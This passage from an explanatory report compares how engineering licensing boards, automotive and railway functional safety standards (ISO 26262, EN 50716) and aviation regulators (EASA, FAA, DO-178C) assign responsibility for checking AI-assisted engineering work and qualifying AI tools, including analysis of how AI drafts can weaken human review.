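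| | Check on AI output | Records of AI use | Telling the client | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Be able to reproduce it without AI | Required | Not mentioned | Guidelines on a binding rule |
| NCEES, Position Statement 6.10 | Independent checks before use | Recommended | Not mentioned | Recommendation |
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review for accuracy and completeness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Advice on binding rules |
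| PEGNL | Independent verification | Required | Required if AI materially influences the work | Breach "could lead to discipline" |
| Cortis and colleagues | Depends on the risk | Recommended | Not mentioned | Advice only |

Only North Carolina asks for reproduction. Under the Texas advisory, an engineer should review the output to ensure it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles. The advisory does not mention involvement before the draft exists, so a thorough check of finished plans seems to satisfy it, although the underlying rules may require more.

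In Newfoundland and Labrador, an engineer must verify AI-generated designs independently, "using traditional methods or professional judgment". The engineer with the bracing walls could comply by doing the wind calculations. But the word "or" weakens the rule, because someone who had only read through the plans could claim to have applied professional judgement. PEGNL's examples are clearer. In one, it approves of using AI to optimise a manual structural design if the engineer then checks the result by hand against codes and standards. Because a person has produced a design before the AI tool starts, the engineer can more easily notice what the tool has changed.

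PEGNL also goes furthest in asking for evidence about the tool. At a minimum, engineers and firms must test it on problems with known answers, check how its output responds to changes in the input, look for conditions in which it fails, and record the results. PEGNL accepts that full testing may not be practical for tools built on language models, whose inner workings users can't inspect and whose developers rarely disclose the training data. For these tools, it expects users to check the supplier's reputation and the documented limitations, and to make up for the missing evidence with more human review. PEGNL expects engineers to apply independent judgement to the output of any tool, so good test results don't remove the need for review.

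A firm that holds a permit must decide which AI tools its staff may use, set up quality checks on the output, audit its AI systems and train its engineers. PEGNL places the duty to test on both engineers and permit holders. At the chemical plant, the engineer and the firm each relied on the other, and under this guideline neither could use that as an excuse. But the guideline leaves open who runs the tests, so unless the firm's policy names someone, each could still assume that the other has run them.

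PEGNL requires engineers to disclose their use of AI, which NSPE's ethics board leaves to their discretion. An engineer in Newfoundland and Labrador must tell clients when AI influences a project's outcome, timing or cost, and obtain their informed consent. In another passage, PEGNL asks engineers to reference the tools in every professional document that involved AI, however minor the use. It is unclear which passage applies to an engineer who used a chatbot to tidy a paragraph.

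Cortis and colleagues write that engineers are personally responsible for the work they sign off and cannot delegate that responsibility to tools. They match the amount of checking to the risk. A basic review is enough when AI has improved the wording of a text, but a competent engineer needs to compare a technical summary with known data. Work that influences design decisions or safety-critical elements needs formal verification, traceable sources and an independent review. The independent review, which North Carolina's guidelines lack, is useful because a second person may notice what the engineer in charge has come to take for granted.

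The weak point of such a scheme is that somebody has to classify the task before knowing what the AI tool will get wrong. Cortis and colleagues mention structuring inspection records as a routine use of AI, but if the tool omits a cracked weld from the record, the engineer who plans the repairs will never know about it.

### What NCEES did in August 2026

In its position statement, NCEES urged state boards to write their own guidelines or rules on AI. There is no public sign that NCEES went further at its next annual meeting, on 18–21 August 2026. The agenda, NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), lists 96 motions, none with a title that mentions AI. Delegates can propose more motions during the meeting, and NCEES has so far reported only the election results, so a late motion on AI is possible but seems unlikely.

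The committees showed more concern about forged seals. According to NCEES, many state boards have seen more suspected sealing fraud, including work from online brokers with copied or invented seals. The licensure committee discussed replacing seals with the kind of digital authentication banks use. This would show that a seal belonged to the engineer named on it, but not whether that engineer had supervised the work.

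### No engineer disciplined so far

As of early October 2026, no licensing board is publicly known to have disciplined an engineer over AI-assisted work, but lawyers have already been disciplined over theirs. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) describes the US patent office's public reprimand of a California patent attorney who submitted a chart with AI-invented citations to the official record of the patent in dispute. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals suspended a lawyer for six months after a federal appeals court had done the same. He had filed a brief containing material invented by AI and then made false statements to the court about his use of AI.

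The difference probably has more to do with how easily errors are caught than with how carefully engineers use AI. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check citations and can look one up in minutes. Few people outside a project read its structural calculations, and an error in them may stay hidden for years.

Boards also depend heavily on complaints. Clinton Campbell Jr., a member of Arizona's licensing board, writes in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that some states now limit a board to the specific allegations in a complaint, even if the investigation turns up other concerns. If Client W had complained only about misaligned dimensions, a board in such a state might have been unable to investigate whether Engineer A had supervised the plans.

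A board doesn't need a special rule on AI to bring a case. In August 2025, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers disciplined an engineer for negligence because he had sealed materially deficient structural documents for a duplex (*Final Order*, 2025). He had to pay a $1,000 fine and $2,557.95 in costs, and may not practise structural engineering until he passes a 16-hour exam. The charge concerned the state of the documents, so it would have been the same if software had drafted them. Some past cases could therefore have involved AI without anyone recording it.

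Boards can also act when the documents contain no errors. The Nevada Board's *The Nevada Connection* (2019) describes an engineer who admitted, in an Oklahoma case, that he had sealed documents for five projects without direct control or personal supervision of the work. One project was a timber-frame structure for the Oklahoma City Zoo. He signed the cover sheet of the calculations the day he received the request and sealed it the next day. An engineer who does the same with AI-drafted calculations could face the same charge. North Carolina's record-keeping duty would make it harder to invent a history of supervision afterwards.

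Discipline of this kind usually comes after the engineer has sealed the work. In the same issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Monica Gilmore, executive director of Mississippi's licensing board, notes that engineers will be held accountable for whatever they seal. She asks, "Is that accountability enough?" and suggests that anyone who uses AI should verify the information they rely on.

### A licensed person at the AI developer

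All these duties fall on the people who use AI, but NSPE has also proposed a supervisor for those who build it. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that was preparing a framework for managing AI risks, NSPE called for licensed engineers or "duly certified individuals" to take part in AI development. Rick Guerra, NSPE's president at the time, wrote that such a person should make the decisions that bear on protecting the public and have the authority to approve or reject a project's process or methodology. He argued that this would reduce the risk of an AI application failing. NSPE's *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) adds that licensing ensures that people have the necessary qualifications, experience and accountability.

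There is a good case for putting this power inside the company that develops the model. The engineer who seals a set of plans can't inspect the model's training data or delay its release, as PEGNL effectively admits in its concession about language models. Someone at the developer could do both, and might find it easier to resist a launch date if they had a licence to lose.

An engineering licence may not be the right qualification. An exam in structural or chemical engineering shows little about whether someone can judge how a language model was trained, and the value of certification, NSPE's alternative, depends on what the certificate tests. General-purpose models add another difficulty, because their developers don't know whether a customer will use them for safety-critical work such as placing bracing walls. The power to reject could also mean little if the company can replace anyone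 who uses it.

If those problems could be solved, the developer's engineer could stop the release of a tool that often fails to check how far a beam sags. But that engineer would never see the 6-metre beam in a particular building, and somebody who does would still have to calculate that it sags 28 mm.

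## Cars, industry and railways: safety managers, independent assessors and the classing of AI tools

Few of the engineers who design car steering, factory shutdown systems or railway signals seal their work. They usually follow functional safety standards, which give duties to companies and describe the roles they must fill. No board licenses safety managers, and the standards rely instead on written appointments, checks by people outside the project team, and rules for the software tools that engineers use. Under those rules, a language model that drafts a failure analysis is a tool, and the evidence a company needs about the model depends heavily on how much the company trusts the person who checks the draft.

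### Named people with documented competence

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, including their software, and the car and railway standards adapt many of its ideas. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the level for functions that must fail least often. An organisation responsible for a safety-related system, or for one stage of its life, must appoint one or more people to take overall responsibility, coordinate the safety work and make sure that the organisation can demonstrate the result.

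The organisation must also make sure these people are competent and must document their competence. How much competence a job demands depends on the possible consequences of a failure, the SIL, how much supervision the person needs, and how new the design and design procedures are.

Having a language model draft a hazard analysis is a new design procedure, so whoever reviews the draft should have to meet a higher standard. Someone who has reviewed colleagues' analyses for twenty years knows what they tend to forget, but a model may leave out different things. At the chemical plant, the firm's records might have shown that the engineer understood the chemistry, but probably not whether the engineer could spot a language model's omissions.

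IEC 61508 also requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether the system is safe enough. An independent person can do this at SIL 1, but SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. At the levels in between, a complex or novel design is a reason to choose the more independent assessor.

### Who may review whom in a car project

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The ratings produce an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. This level determines how rigorous and independent the later safety work must be, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains.

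The safety manager oversees the activities that functional safety requires and makes sure people carry them out. This role is broader but shallower than responsible charge. A safety manager plans a failure analysis and tracks its progress, but need not direct its engineering decisions.

The standard adds three kinds of check, which it calls confirmation measures. Confirmation reviews examine important safety documents, a functional safety audit examines whether the project followed its processes, and a functional safety assessment judges the product as a whole. Each measure has a required degree of independence:

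- I0: the company should carry out the check, and if it does, the checker must not be the author.
- I1: the company must carry out the check, and the checker must not be the author.
- I2: the checker must come from another team and report to a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must come from another department or organisation, independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

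For a failure analysis, the required degree of independence rises from I1 at ASIL A to I3 at ASIL D. The initial hazard analysis needs I3 whatever the rating. That makes sense because this analysis determines the rating, so an author who underrated a hazard would otherwise also weaken the check on it.

An engineer who prompts a language model to write a failure analysis and accepts its draft is the author, so somebody else has to do the confirmation review. The standard defines independence in relation to the people responsible for creating the document, and a model can't be responsible for anything. A company short of staff might still count the engineer who reviewed the draft as the independent reviewer, because the model wrote the text.

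At the end of the project, a named person signs the release for production. This signature is a car project's closest equivalent to an engineer's seal, but it certifies much less about what the signer personally did. The reviewers, the assessor (who can recommend rejection) and the person who signs the release share the power to refuse. Independence at I3 protects a reviewer from the manager whose deadline is at stake. The safety manager has less protection, because the company makes the appointment and can usually replace them.

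### Railway roles that one person may not combine

EN 50716 covers railway software in Europe. It replaced EN 50128, a 2011 standard for railway control and protection software, and keeps its main roles. The designer works out how the software will meet its requirements. The verifier checks that each stage of the work follows correctly from the previous one. The validator judges whether the finished software suits its intended use and agrees or refuses to release it. The assessor independently judges the whole.

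EN 50128 specified which roles one person could combine. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, a designer could also write the code but could not test it. The verifier could not be the designer, the programmer or the tester, and normally could not be the validator either. The validator could not report to the project manager, who had a delivery date to meet. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, the same person could be both verifier and validator, but the assessor still had to be independent of the project.

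AI tools can undermine this separation even when different people in different teams write and test the code. Suppose a requirement states that a train's doors must stay locked until the train has stopped. The programmer's language model writes code that treats any speed below 1 km/h as "stopped". The tester uses the same model to write test cases from the same requirement. The tests rely on the same assumption, so they pass, even though the doors can open while the train is still rolling.

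Giving the tester a different model would help less than expected. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites research on more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, and that the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. The railway roles assume that two people interpret a requirement independently. To preserve that independence, the tester could write down the expected results before consulting any model.

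### From tool impact to tool confidence level

A faulty software tool can put an error into a product or hide an existing one. ISO 26262 therefore requires companies to assess how far each tool could introduce errors that compromise safety, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes. The company classifies the tool for a particular use and, depending on the result, may have to qualify it for that use.

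Suppose a supplier is developing electric power steering. A sudden, unwanted turn at speed could kill people, so the supplier rates that hazard ASIL D. The supplier has a language model draft the failure analysis, a table of how each part can fail and what would happen next. For the sensor that measures the driver's effort at the wheel, the draft lists a lost signal and a frozen signal but omits slow drift, in which the reading gradually moves away from the true value and the motor starts to pull the car to one side.

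The supplier first determines the tool impact (TI) class. A tool is TI1 only if there is an argument that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Every other tool is TI2. There is no TI3, although some online guides list one. The model writes only a document, but if it omits the row for slow drift, nobody adds a second sensor to compare with the first, so the model is TI2.

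The company next rates tool error detection (TD), its confidence that something in the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything less gives TD3. Safeguards outside the tool can count, and here the main one is an expert who reads the draft.

The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). Despite the name, a higher level means the company needs more evidence before relying on the tool.

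| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

If the supplier considers expert review highly reliable, the model is TCL1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence in the review makes it TCL2, and lower confidence makes it TCL3. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes the same sequence and adds that only TCL1 is adequate for safety-critical use. That restriction applies to unqualified tools, since a company may use a TCL2 or TCL3 tool once it has the required evidence.

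The standard offers four ways to get that evidence: a record of successful earlier use, an evaluation of how the vendor developed the tool, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. At ASIL D it recommends the last two most strongly for both TCL2 and TCL3, so the difference between TCL1 and the higher levels matters more to the steering supplier than the difference between TCL2 and TCL3.

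### Trust in the reviewer removes the demand for evidence

Qualifying a language model would be hard. The supplier can't make an AI company redevelop its model under a safety standard, so it would have to rely on testing. Suppose the supplier wants to show that the model misses no more than 1% of failure modes. Tan recalls a statistical rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The supplier would therefore need about 300 known failure modes, and the model would have to find every one. Failure modes from the same steering system are unlikely to be independent trials, so the supplier would need more than 300.

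According to *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), code generation by foundation models would need the strictest category of qualification, and every new version of the tool would have to go through the lengthy and expensive process again. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) assigns full responsibility for qualification to the company that uses the tool, although a vendor can help by supplying test reports and documentation.

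If the supplier judges that expert review gives high confidence of catching the model's errors (TD1), it doesn't have to run the 300 test cases or repeat them for every new version. ISO 26262 doesn't attach a number to "high". The supplier makes this judgement about its own staff, and a TD1 rating saves it a great deal of money.

None of this is improper in itself. A compiler whose output engineers test thoroughly doesn't need the same evidence as one whose output they ship untested. But testing a compiled program is a different kind of check from reading a failure analysis. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* treats qualification as necessary when a process does not detect safety-critical failures "systematically and comprehensively". A reviewer can go through every row of a draft systematically and still miss that there is no row for slow drift, because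 finding that gap requires thinking about the sensor independently.

The reviewer's catch rate can also fall while the rating stays the same, as it did in the invented figures for the better hazard tool. A company that had never measured the catch rate could give the same rating before and after the fall, because its written review procedure would be unchanged.

Eskube's *Tiered Governance Model for AI Usage in the Safety Lifecycle* (2026) is an internal consultancy draft, so it gives only a hint of how practitioners think. It lists an alternative to qualifying an AI tool, in which the company adds error-detection checks to its process until the tool reaches TCL1. This is a sound use of the standard if the checks catch errors. For tools whose vendors update the models without warning, the draft suggests full human review of every output. The process would then depend most on the reviewer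 when past experience with the model is least reliable as a guide to its current behaviour.

### How NVIDIA classed an AI reviewer

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for cars, has classified one of its own AI tools in this way. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe a tool that examines software requirements for the company's vehicle operating system. It can flag requirements that are incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent, but it cannot edit them. They rate the tool TI2 because it could mask an error, and TD1 because of safeguards inside the tool, rules for its users and checks later in development. They expect an overall result of TCL1. This is the company's own position, not an assessor's finding.

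This arrangement is more cautious than the steering supplier's. The model only comments on the requirements, so nothing is deleted if it fails to comment. NVIDIA tunes it to favour false alarms over missed defects, and its findings must not be the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate. Di Miscio and Saracino also list automation bias among the risks. They would let AI generate documents only after AI review has become "boringly reliable". Under that condition, the steering supplier could not yet have used its model in the failure analysis.

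Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool by pointing out that thousands of documents create tens of millions of pairs to compare, and that checking them all by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. Yet the proposed argument for the quality of the requirements is "human review augmented by" the tool's analysis, and human reviewers can't catch the tool's misses in pairs they have no time to read.

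For those pairs the tool can hardly make matters worse, because nobody would have compared them anyway, and later testing may catch some of the errors. The danger is that engineers will treat the absence of a flag as clearance for pairs they used to compare themselves, which would remove an existing check. The TD1 rating therefore depends on whether engineers keep making their own comparisons after the tool is introduced.

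### New rules on AI tools are still drafts

The car industry has a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles*, 2024), which deals with AI systems inside the vehicle. Its clause on software tools covers the tools engineers use to build AI models. ISO states in its description that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that themselves use AI, so the steering supplier has to rely on the ordinary tool rules in ISO 26262.

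ISO/IEC TS 22440 should eventually fill part of the gap. It follows the technical report TR 5469, and a working group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing it in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples in that order. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. In June 2026 ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed the specification as a draft and drew attention to its Annex C, on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

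Annex C may give companies a method designed for AI tools, but its text is still circulating among standards committees and isn't freely available. The specification's published scope suggests that it will add little about people. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, lists requirements on terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, but none on roles. Engineers are to use Part 1 with the existing functional safety standards, so those would still determine who reviews and who assesses. The purpose stated for Part 2 in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* also focuses on AI inside safety functions, although the scope includes AI that helps engineers design them.

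Railways are further along. In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment to EN 50716 that adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The comment period ended on 26 June, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* gives a planned publication date of April 2027.

The draft clarifies that a railway company may use AI in any of the standard's three classes of support tool. The classes resemble the three in IEC 61508, as the tool-qualification company Validas notes. Class T1 is for tools whose output can't contribute to the running software, such as text editors. T2 tools, such as test programs, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, can put errors into the software directly or indirectly. The standard's table of software architecture techniques, which includes AI, does not apply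 directly to support tools or to the production of source code.

These classes don't fit AI drafting well. Under the older definitions, a tool that helps with requirements or design counts as T1 as long as it doesn't generate code. A language model that drafts requirements could therefore end up in the same class as a text editor, even though the model, unlike the editor, can omit a safety requirement, such as that the doors stay locked. A company could reasonably argue that an AI-drafted requirement contributes to the code indirectly and classify the model as T3.

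The draft also says that companies should record the versions of any models, data sets or outside services that change over time, and should consider keeping local copies so that they can reproduce results later. These records and copies would be useful evidence after an accident. The draft acknowledges that keeping them may require the vendor's cooperation when the company uses a cloud service.

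The amendment offers guidance about people but imposes no new duties on them. According to iTeh Standards, it covers the independence of roles, the competence of people who use AI tools, and the checking of the tools' output. The full text is on sale. The guidance would be most useful if it addressed programmers and testers who consult the same model, which the existing rules on combining roles don't prevent. One of the draft's examples of generative AI use is comparing test results with expected results, so a single model could end up writing the code, writing the tests and checking the results.

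### Should companies qualify the tool or the workflow?

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that qualification should examine the workflow rather than the tool. The workflow here means the order in which people and the model do the analysis and what information each is given. A plausible but incomplete list of hazards isn't a malfunction in the usual sense, yet it makes the reviewer less likely to think of what is missing.

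Siddique describes four ways in which an AI draft can weaken its reviewer. In the steering example, the draft's categories draw the reviewer's attention to signals that stop and away from signals that drift. Checking the existing rows takes time that the reviewer could have spent looking for missing ones. If the reviewer does think of slow drift, its absence from the draft is a reason to doubt the idea. And managers who have seen the model produce a draft in minutes allow less time for the review.

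The paper turns this into a formula. Let *q* be the share of safety issues that an engineer finds when working alone, and *a* the share that the model finds. If the engineer reviews the model's draft, together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *t* × *q*

where *s* is the share of the engineer's ability that survives exposure to the draft, and *t* is the share of the normal time that remains. Siddique sets *q* at 85% and *a* at 65%. For *s*, the paper multiplies 0.8 for the narrower framing, 0.3 for the time left for searching and 0.7 for self-doubt, which gives 0.168. With a 40% cut in time, *t* is 0.6. The reviewer then catches under 9% of the issues that the model missed, and the two together find 68%. The engineer alone would have found 85%.

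Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 0.3 looks especially harsh because it assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much, whereas people usually find the most obvious hazards first. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a model finds 65% of issues, the reviewer would have to catch 57% of its misses to match the engineer working alone. Siddique states that under these conditions a model would need to find at least 74% of issues to avoid making the analysis worse, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%.

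The model gives a much better result when the engineer completes an analysis first and then asks the AI system to look for gaps. Siddique calculates that they find 90% this way, but that figure assumes the engineer has the full time, while the 68% assumes a 40% cut. The next table compares the approaches on equal terms. Siddique publishes all three full-time figures and the 68%, and the other two come from applying the same cut to the engineer's own analysis.

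| Share of safety issues found | Full time | 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% | 51% |
| Model drafts, engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Engineer analyses first, model looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

The engineer should clearly go first if there is enough time, but with 40% less time the order hardly matters, and either way of using the model beats the engineer alone. The assumption that 40% less time means 40% fewer finds is crude, but the table still suggests that the person who sets the schedule influences the analysis as much as the person who chooses the tool. In a car project, a manager who isn't named in the tool's classification may set the schedule.

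A defender of ISO 26262 has a good answer to part of this criticism. The standard classifies a tool for a particular use, and TD depends on the checks around the tool, so the same language model could be TCL1 in one workflow and TCL3 in another. Everything Siddique describes is a reason to refuse a TD1 rating when an engineer only reviews an AI draft. The defender could add that an I3 reviewer and an assessor will also look at the analysis, and that a missing failure mode is an erroneous output whether or not anyone calls it a malfunction.

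This answer shows that the existing scheme can accommodate the workflow, but not that companies apply it correctly. TD rates confidence in detection, and a company can express that confidence without having measured anything. Later reviewers don't fully make up for this, because they usually read the same draft and can be influenced by it in the same way. As Siddique points out, a failure analysis that an engineer thought through can look identical on paper to one that an engineer skimmed. An assessor should therefore ask who did what in which order, how the model performs on comparable tasks, and how many of the failure modes came from the model with only light editing.

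Requiring a company to support a TD1 rating with evidence about its reviewers would largely reconcile the two positions. The company could delete known failure modes from finished failure analyses and count how many the reviewers restore under normal deadlines. If they restored all of 30 deleted failure modes, Tan's rule of thumb would let the company claim with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 10%. This test would cost much less than qualifying a language model, and its result would stay useful for longer than the result of testing one model version, though a much better model could still make the reviewers careless.

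Some companies may respond by banning language models from safety work. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn against both unwarranted rejection and over-reliance. They sort uses by how autonomously the model acts, how much its output affects and how easily people can inspect that output. A failure analysis drafted by a model is hard to inspect because the draft doesn't show what the model left out.

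Where a program can check the model's output, the reviewer matters less. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes this kind of checking for data used by the European Train Control System, which supervises train speeds. A language model helped draft a catalogue of 147 rules. In the proposed workflow, the model suggests steps, a mathematical checker accepts or rejects them, an engineer confirms the result, and a log pairs every suggestion with the checker's verdict. An assessor could use the log to see who or what checked each item. But the checker misses errors that no rule covers or that a wrong rule allows, so people still have to review the rules.

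Tan applies the same idea to whole projects by dividing the work into small units and deciding for each whether AI takes part and what must happen before anyone accepts its output. Some units require an automatic check, others require a decision by an authorised person, and others exclude AI altogether. Tan insists that a person's recorded acceptance gives a result authority but doesn't make it correct.

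In Tan's trial, an AI system wrote a program that generated the shape of part of an aircraft wing's main beam, one of 17 units in the analysis. The program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Tan devised the method, ran the trial only once, and does not claim that the part is safe. A conventional stress calculation later gave stresses that looked acceptable, but it had not shown that the answer would hold steady on a finer grid. Tan's rules, fixed before the run, did not allow a pass on those results, so the decision went to an engineer.

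## Aircraft software: the approved organisation and the rule on unchecked tool output

If the AI-generated wing beam in Tan's trial were going into a real airliner, the engineer who accepted it would be the first of several people to sign. The European Union approves whole organisations to design aircraft, and several people in each organisation check the work. Aviation also has a strict rule on software tools, under which a company's duty to prove that a tool is reliable depends largely on whether anyone verifies the tool's output.

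### Who signs for an aircraft design in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants design organisation approvals to companies that design aircraft, engines and parts. EASA's *21.A.231 Scope* contains the rules for these approvals and the agency's guidance on them. A company must appoint a head of the design organisation, who has authority over its design work and is accountable for its management system. The head nominates a chief of airworthiness and a chief of independent monitoring, who both have direct access to the head.

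Suppose an engineer writes a report showing that a cabin pressure system meets the safety requirements. A compliance verification engineer checks it and signs it to show approval. A company normally has one such engineer for each subject, and that person must not have created the data. The airworthiness office then checks that the set of compliance documents is complete, signs them for release and confirms to the head that everyone has finished the required work.

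Finally, the head or an authorised representative signs a declaration of compliance. Under the British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *21.A.20 Demonstration of compliance with the type certification basis*, a company can make this declaration only after completing its inspections and tests, including flight tests.

The verification engineer signs for the technical content of a particular document. According to EASA, the head signs to confirm that the company followed the procedures in its handbook. This is sensible, because nobody could personally check every calculation for an airliner, but the head certifies much less than an engineer does by sealing work under responsible charge.

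A company that wants a language model to draft compliance reports may need EASA's approval first, because it must get approval before making significant changes to its management system, including changes to how compliance is independently verified. Using a model to correct grammar would hardly count as a significant change, but having it check reports before the verification engineer reads them might. The company also has to account for design work by subcontractors, so it can't avoid these duties by hiring a firm that uses AI.

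EASA can grant a company with enough experience the privilege of approving certain major changes and repairs without the agency's involvement. The company must keep evidence that someone independently checked the work, and a named person must sign the approval. If AI-drafted analysis supports such a change, the company's own staff may be the only people who look for errors before the change goes into an aircraft.

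### Delegation in the United States

In the United States, a company seeking approval for an aircraft design must show that the design complies with the rules, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether it does. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate much of this work. Some delegates are individuals, called designated engineering representatives, who can approve technical data in their specialty. They may be the manufacturer's employees or independent consultants.

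The FAA also delegates authority to organisations, many of them manufacturers, through an Organization Designation Authorization. Selected employees, known as unit members, make findings on the FAA's behalf while the organisation pays their salaries, whereas a European verification engineer acts only for the company.

Delegation doesn't relieve the applicant of responsibility. In an earlier edition of its software guidance, the FAA told applicants that they had to carry out the planned activities and produce the required data regardless of the agency's level of involvement. An applicant couldn't defend a faulty AI-written module on the grounds that the FAA or its delegate had approved it.

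### Who in the organisation can refuse?

The best argument for making an organisation responsible is that it can keep checking work when individuals leave. In the ethics case, Engineer A lost a reviewer when Engineer B retired and nobody replaced B. Under EASA's guidance, a design organisation should have a procedure for replacing absent verification engineers. If it has no chief of airworthiness, its head can supervise airworthiness work directly, but typically for no more than six months. A substantial loss of staff or experience counts as a significant change, which the agency must approve.

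An organisation can also provide resources that an individual engineer lacks. EASA requires the organisation to have enough experienced staff, with the authority and facilities to do their jobs. If the head doesn't control the necessary resources, a senior company manager should provide them and sign the handbook's binding statement alongside the head. The organisation must also collect and analyse reports of problems with aircraft in service, which it can keep doing long after the original designers have left.

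The third advantage is auditing. A design organisation must monitor its own work, and its auditors should have access to every department and, where necessary, to subcontractors. They could discover, before an accident or a complaint, that a verification engineer had signed forty AI-drafted reports in one afternoon. EASA can limit, suspend or revoke the approval of an organisation that fails to meet its obligations.

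The main worry is that nobody who signs may feel able to refuse. The verification engineer may expect the airworthiness office to catch a problem, while the office assumes the engineer has already checked the substance. EASA's rules give some grounds for this worry. Auditors must be independent of the managers whose work they audit, but verification engineers only need to not have created the data themselves, and they may work alongside the people who did. A verification engineer could therefore report to the manager who has to meet the deadline.

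EASA offers some protection. Companies must give technical staff appropriate authority, and their safety policies should commit them to a "just culture", which means not blaming people for errors consistent with their training and experience. That helps an engineer who has made an honest mistake more than one who correctly rejects a report and delays an aircraft by three months.

The US Congress acted on a similar worry after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it unlawful for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA. Unit members remain company employees under the law, which is meant to protect their power to refuse.

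Language models could increase the pressure on verification engineers. If a department with one verification engineer for a subject starts producing twenty compliance reports a week on it instead of five, that engineer has a quarter of the time to check each one. The company would still have every signature its handbook requires, but to keep the checks as thorough as before, it would have to nominate more verification engineers or accept fewer reports.

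### When a software tool needs qualification

Most aircraft software follows DO-178C, a standard from the US industry body RTCA, published in Europe as ED-12C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the rules on software. A company may use another method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it. EASA and the FAA harmonised this guidance with the FAA's *AC 20-115D* as far as practicable, so companies in Europe and the United States follow much the same rule.

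DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing and verifying software. A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems assigns each piece of software a level based on how severe the consequences of its failure could be. Level A is the most demanding, and Level D has far fewer objectives. The applicant is responsible for meeting all applicable objectives.

A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process in the standard and nobody verifies its output as the standard requires. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, qualification should make engineers at least as confident in the tool as in the work it replaces, shortens or automates, according to the *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* (Kornecki, 2007). The FAA sponsored the handbook but did not adopt it as policy.

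The handbook also reproduces three questions from an FAA order of the time. A tool needed qualification only if the answer to all three was yes:

- Could the tool put an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one?
- Will its output go without the verification that the standard specifies?
- Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires?

Companies can therefore either verify a tool's output or qualify the tool. Kornecki notes that verification usually takes much less effort and that companies had used many development tools successfully without qualifying them. ISO 26262 offers a similar choice, but a car company rates its own confidence in the checks, whereas DO-178C specifies the checks.

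DO-178C also changed how companies decide how much evidence a tool needs. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C replaced the old categories of development and verification tools with new criteria, and moved the detailed requirements to a separate document, DO-330. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and could introduce an error. The other two criteria, described in Pothon's *Dissimilar tools*, cover tools that could fail to detect an error. Criterion 2 applies if the company also uses the result of the automated check to justify reducing some other process, and Criterion 3 applies if it doesn't.

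The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 requires the most evidence and TQL-5 the least. The values below follow the table in EASA's guidance.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Automates a check that also justifies reducing another process (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
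| Automates a check only (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

### A cabin pressure warning, checked by people

In this invented example, a company is developing a module that warns pilots when the cabin loses pressure, and the safety assessment has put it at Level B. The module must sound an alarm if the cabin air becomes as thin as it is at 10,000 feet, and display a fault message if the pressure sensor fails.

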